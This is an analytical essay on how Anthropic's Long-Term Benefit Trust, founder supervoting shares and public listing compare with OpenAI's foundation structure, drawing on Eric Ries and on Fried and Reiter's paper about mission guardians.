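Ries doesn't appear to have addressed the problem of the stockholders' power over the trust. He explained the trustees' power over the board to Warner, Aakash and Software Engineering Daily, but he didn't raise this problem with them or with Masters of Scale. *Incorruptible* may cover it.

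By Ries's standards this is a serious omission, because he harshly criticizes protections that can lapse. On Software Engineering Daily he told the story of Twilio, a communications software company whose founder, Jeff Lawson, agreed that his extra votes would expire seven years after the company went public. Lawson was out as chief executive 199 days after they expired. Anthropic's trust is safer, since it does not expire on a fixed date and 85% is a high bar, but other people can still remove its protection.

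### What the listing changes

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the listing. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them some to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The seven founders had split their stake roughly evenly, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that without extra votes they would have had only a limited voice after the listing. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The plan resulted in the Class F stock, which carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote.

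This has probably changed who can end the trust. If the 85% rule still applies and counts the Class F share in full, everyone other than the founders would have only 49.9% of the votes and could not reach 85% without them. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the remaining votes.

The actual arrangement may make it easier for the founders to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that they can do so if the employees join them. Anthropic has created a separate class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. It carries no economic rights, and its holders can vote only on certain limited matters, probably including changes to the trust.

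If so, Anthropic has largely answered the worry about Amazon and Google. It says that its strategic business partners mainly hold another class of stock, Class N, which has no votes except where the law requires them. But the trust is now weakest against the founders, whom it would have to restrain if they took too many risks with a new model. The employees would be the remaining check. Many joined because of the mission, but many also own stock that would lose value if the trustees held back an important product.

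The listing also makes a takeover, the danger Ries stresses most, much less likely. He told Masters of Scale that activist investors bought a small percentage of Whole Foods, the grocery chain, forced it to sell itself, and made $500 million in six months. Nobody could do this to Anthropic by buying shares on Nasdaq, because the founders and the trust can choose the whole board between them.

Anthropic is also more exposed than Whole Foods to financial gravity that doesn't depend on votes. Whole Foods never had an unprofitable quarter and didn't need to raise money, but Ries says that its leaders still obsessed over the stock price. Anthropic has to pay for its computing commitments, and some of its suppliers are now also its investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments and bought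 about $1 billion of its stock. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from it.

Going public has given outsiders one new way to defend the mission. Delaware law lets stockholders sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but they must normally hold at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth more than $19 billion. In a listed company, stockholders need only $2 million worth of shares, which a campaign group with a rich donor could afford. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over that balance.

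The trust could matter most when the founders are gone. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. Ries told Hacker News readers that most companies fail "the test of succession". The trust has an advantage over a credo here, because the directors chosen by the trustees could refuse to hire a chief executive who did not care about safety, and dismiss one who stopped caring. Johnson & Johnson had no outside body with that power when Johnson died.

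## Why does Ries think Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's?

Ries thinks Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, which he partly blames for the OpenAI board's reversal in November 2023. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so, but they gave in and reinstated him five days later.

### How OpenAI got its present structure

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit without needing to make money. Its directors chose their own successors. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a Harvard Law School paper, OpenAI soon decided that donations would not pay for its plans. In 2019 it moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The subsidiary capped the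 profits of investors and employees at a multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

By November 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary. Three of the nonprofit's six board members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. On November 17 the board removed Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Press reports also cited worries that he was releasing products too quickly. When OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

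Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. Sutskever signed the employees' letter, although he had helped remove Altman. On November 22 the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a PBC and reduce the nonprofit to a large shareholder without control. It gave up the second part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. Under the version they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general set several conditions:

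- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' profits.
- Most of the directors must be independent of management.
- The foundation must keep a Safety and Security Committee with the power to halt the release of a model. The committee's chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on the company's board.

### Ries's argument

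Ries told Aakash that OpenAI "only ever had one board", which he called a big mistake. The same people had to guard the mission and supervise the chief executive. Anthropic gives the first job to its trustees and the second to its directors.

He also thinks OpenAI's board had formal power, but the employees, Microsoft and the other investors held the real power. Altman used to say that people could trust him because the board could fire him at any time. But when it did, he was negotiating a tender offer, a deal in which employees stood to make millions by selling some of their shares to investors. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with both money and computing power, had almost no warning. The other investors had ties to Altman.

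These are different problems, and adding a second board would solve only one of them. A separate group of trustees would have faced the same angry employees and the same offer from Microsoft.

Separation would still have helped in two ways. Half of OpenAI's directors, including the chief executive, worked for the company whose mission they were guarding, whereas no trustee works for Anthropic. OpenAI's mission guardians also lost their seats when they lost the fight. If Anthropic's trustees lost a similar fight, they might have to give up the directors they had elected, but they could stay in office and choose the replacements.

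Ries called OpenAI "a really funky example" and said it was hard to know what to learn from such a strange story.

### Did OpenAI have only one board?

Ries's description is accurate for the period before October 2025. OpenAI had several legal entities, but the nonprofit's directors controlled the business directly.

Since then OpenAI has formally had two boards, but in April 2026 seven of the foundation's eight directors made up the company's entire board. Altman was one of the seven, so he helped govern the foundation that was supposed to hold him to the mission. Ries is therefore still mostly right in practice, although the safety committee is an exception. Its chair is not on the company's board, and the committee can stop a release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

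OpenAI says on its website, as quoted by Fried and Reiter, that sharing directors helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". Fragmented governance is a reasonable concern, because two bodies that disagree can paralyze a company. Jesse Fried, the paper's senior author, made a similar point about Anthropic in an interview with Gioino for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). He said that management there also needs the support of the trust or its directors, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

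Ries wants a second body so that people who don't run the business can judge those who do. Seven of the eight directors of OpenAI's foundation can't do that, because they also sit on the company's board and would be judging their own decisions. The foundation could fix this by electing different people to the company's board, without changing its legal structure.

### Does the PBC form make a difference?

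Both companies are now Delaware public benefit corporations, so that legal form can't make Anthropic's structure better. It also places few constraints on directors. They can give stockholders' profits a third or a fifth of the weight in a decision. If they are informed and have no conflict of interest, the law protects their choice unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

The more important differences are in what each company added to the form.

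| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors it elects | All | Four of seven |
| Its members on the company's board | Seven of eight (April 2026) | None |
| Power over a dangerous model | Its safety committee can halt the release | It can replace the directors it elects |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission against profit and other interests |
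| Financial stake | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough | None |
| Who can intervene | The attorneys general | A large majority of stockholders |

On paper, OpenAI has the stronger mission guardian. Its foundation actually has the veto that Ries described to Mixergy, at least on safety.

OpenAI also argues that the foundation's stake makes it the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success, which gives it money to spend on good causes. But every safety decision that costs the company money also costs the foundation money. Fried and Reiter think this could make the directors less willing to sacrifice profit, since they choose which causes the foundation supports.

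Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also has public officials, the attorneys general, who can step in if the guardians neglect their mission, though they may lack the staff or political support to do it well. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms because its structure was getting in the way of a public offering. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

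### What if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei?

Ries judges OpenAI's structure by who held power in practice, and it is fair to judge Anthropic's the same way. One test would be who held power if the trustees filled the vacant seat and their four directors then voted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive.

If Amodei lost his job as chief executive, he would probably stay on the board, because the founders control his seat, and his successor would have to work with a board that included him. OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive and director on the same day, but Anthropic's trust has no power to do that.

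Anthropic's large investors could not vote out the trust's directors, but they could still put pressure on the board. Microsoft did this to OpenAI's board in 2023 by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees, and Amazon or Google could make the same offer to Anthropic's employees.

They could also use their position as suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Suppliers would find it hard to get out of signed contracts, but they could refuse to sign new ones until Amodei returned. Anthropic could hold out for a while, since it had about $131 billion on hand even before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz.

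Employees would be the most powerful group, as they were at OpenAI. A dismissal could quickly reduce the value of their stock, and a mass resignation would be as damaging as it would have been at OpenAI.

Anthropic's employees may also have a power that OpenAI's did not. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' special stock would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, they might be able to defeat the trustees by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to wreck the company.

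How the employees reacted would depend on the trustees' reasons. OpenAI's directors accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave employees little evidence, and the employees sided with him. Many people joined Anthropic because they care about safety. If the trustees could show that Amodei had hidden a serious danger, enough employees might support his dismissal to make it last. A dismissal over a difficult judgment about risk would probably be reversed, as Altman's was.

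Anthropic's structure would protect the trustees from some of what happened to OpenAI's directors, mainly losing their positions. It would not give the trustees much more power than those directors had over the people the company depends on.

### Why does Fried prefer Anthropic's structure?

Fried and Reiter also think Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but for nearly the opposite reason. Ries wants a mission guardian strong enough to resist investors. Fried and Reiter worry about guardians who answer to nobody, and they like that Anthropic's investors can remove theirs.

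Fried and Reiter begin with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. This worked tolerably for about two decades. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the license of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

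They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for caring about safety later left to start competitors. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's termination power a "kill switch". They expect it to stop the trustees from doing anything unreasonable, because the trustees will not want investors to remove them. They also doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

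That last point is the weakest part of their argument. Investors might well support the trustees in an obvious emergency. But if the trustees think a model is dangerous, the investors sincerely think it is safe, and the public can't tell who is right, the investors would have a lot of money at stake and little reason to hold back.

Fried told Gioino that he expects the guardians to "back off" if investors really dislike their plans, and he thinks the kill switch should work this way. But someone who wants a firm mission guardian would see this as the main flaw, as AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued. Fried and Reiter accept that the kill switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little, so Ries can't use their preference for Anthropic to support his own argument.

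Their evidence is also limited, since they know of only three companies with guardians of this kind. OpenAI's failure could support the opposite lesson, that its directors failed because they lacked the power to make Altman's dismissal last, and a kill switch would have made them weaker. It is also uncertain whether the directors acted for the sake of safety. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives, and Gioino reports that former directors testified in a 2026 trial that Altman had misled them.

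The small number of cases is a problem for Ries too. He told Aakash that structures like Anthropic's are more common than people realize, citing Hershey and Patagonia among others. Fried and Reiter reply that the trust that controls Hershey uses the company's profits to support a school, so its interests are much the same as those of the other investors. Patagonia has no outside investors to overrule, so neither company shows what happens when guardians ask investors to give up a large amount of money.

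Part of Fried and Reiter's May 2026 paper is already out of date. At the time, Anthropic's charter required certain board decisions to have the support of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. loops found that the company had since removed that rule, although an unpublished agreement with investors may still give that director some powers.

Fried and Reiter also expected a public offering to dilute the founders' votes, which would have made the kill switch easier for other investors to use. Instead, the founders' new share probably prevents the other investors from ending the trust without them, so the protection that Fried and Reiter valued now depends largely on the founders.
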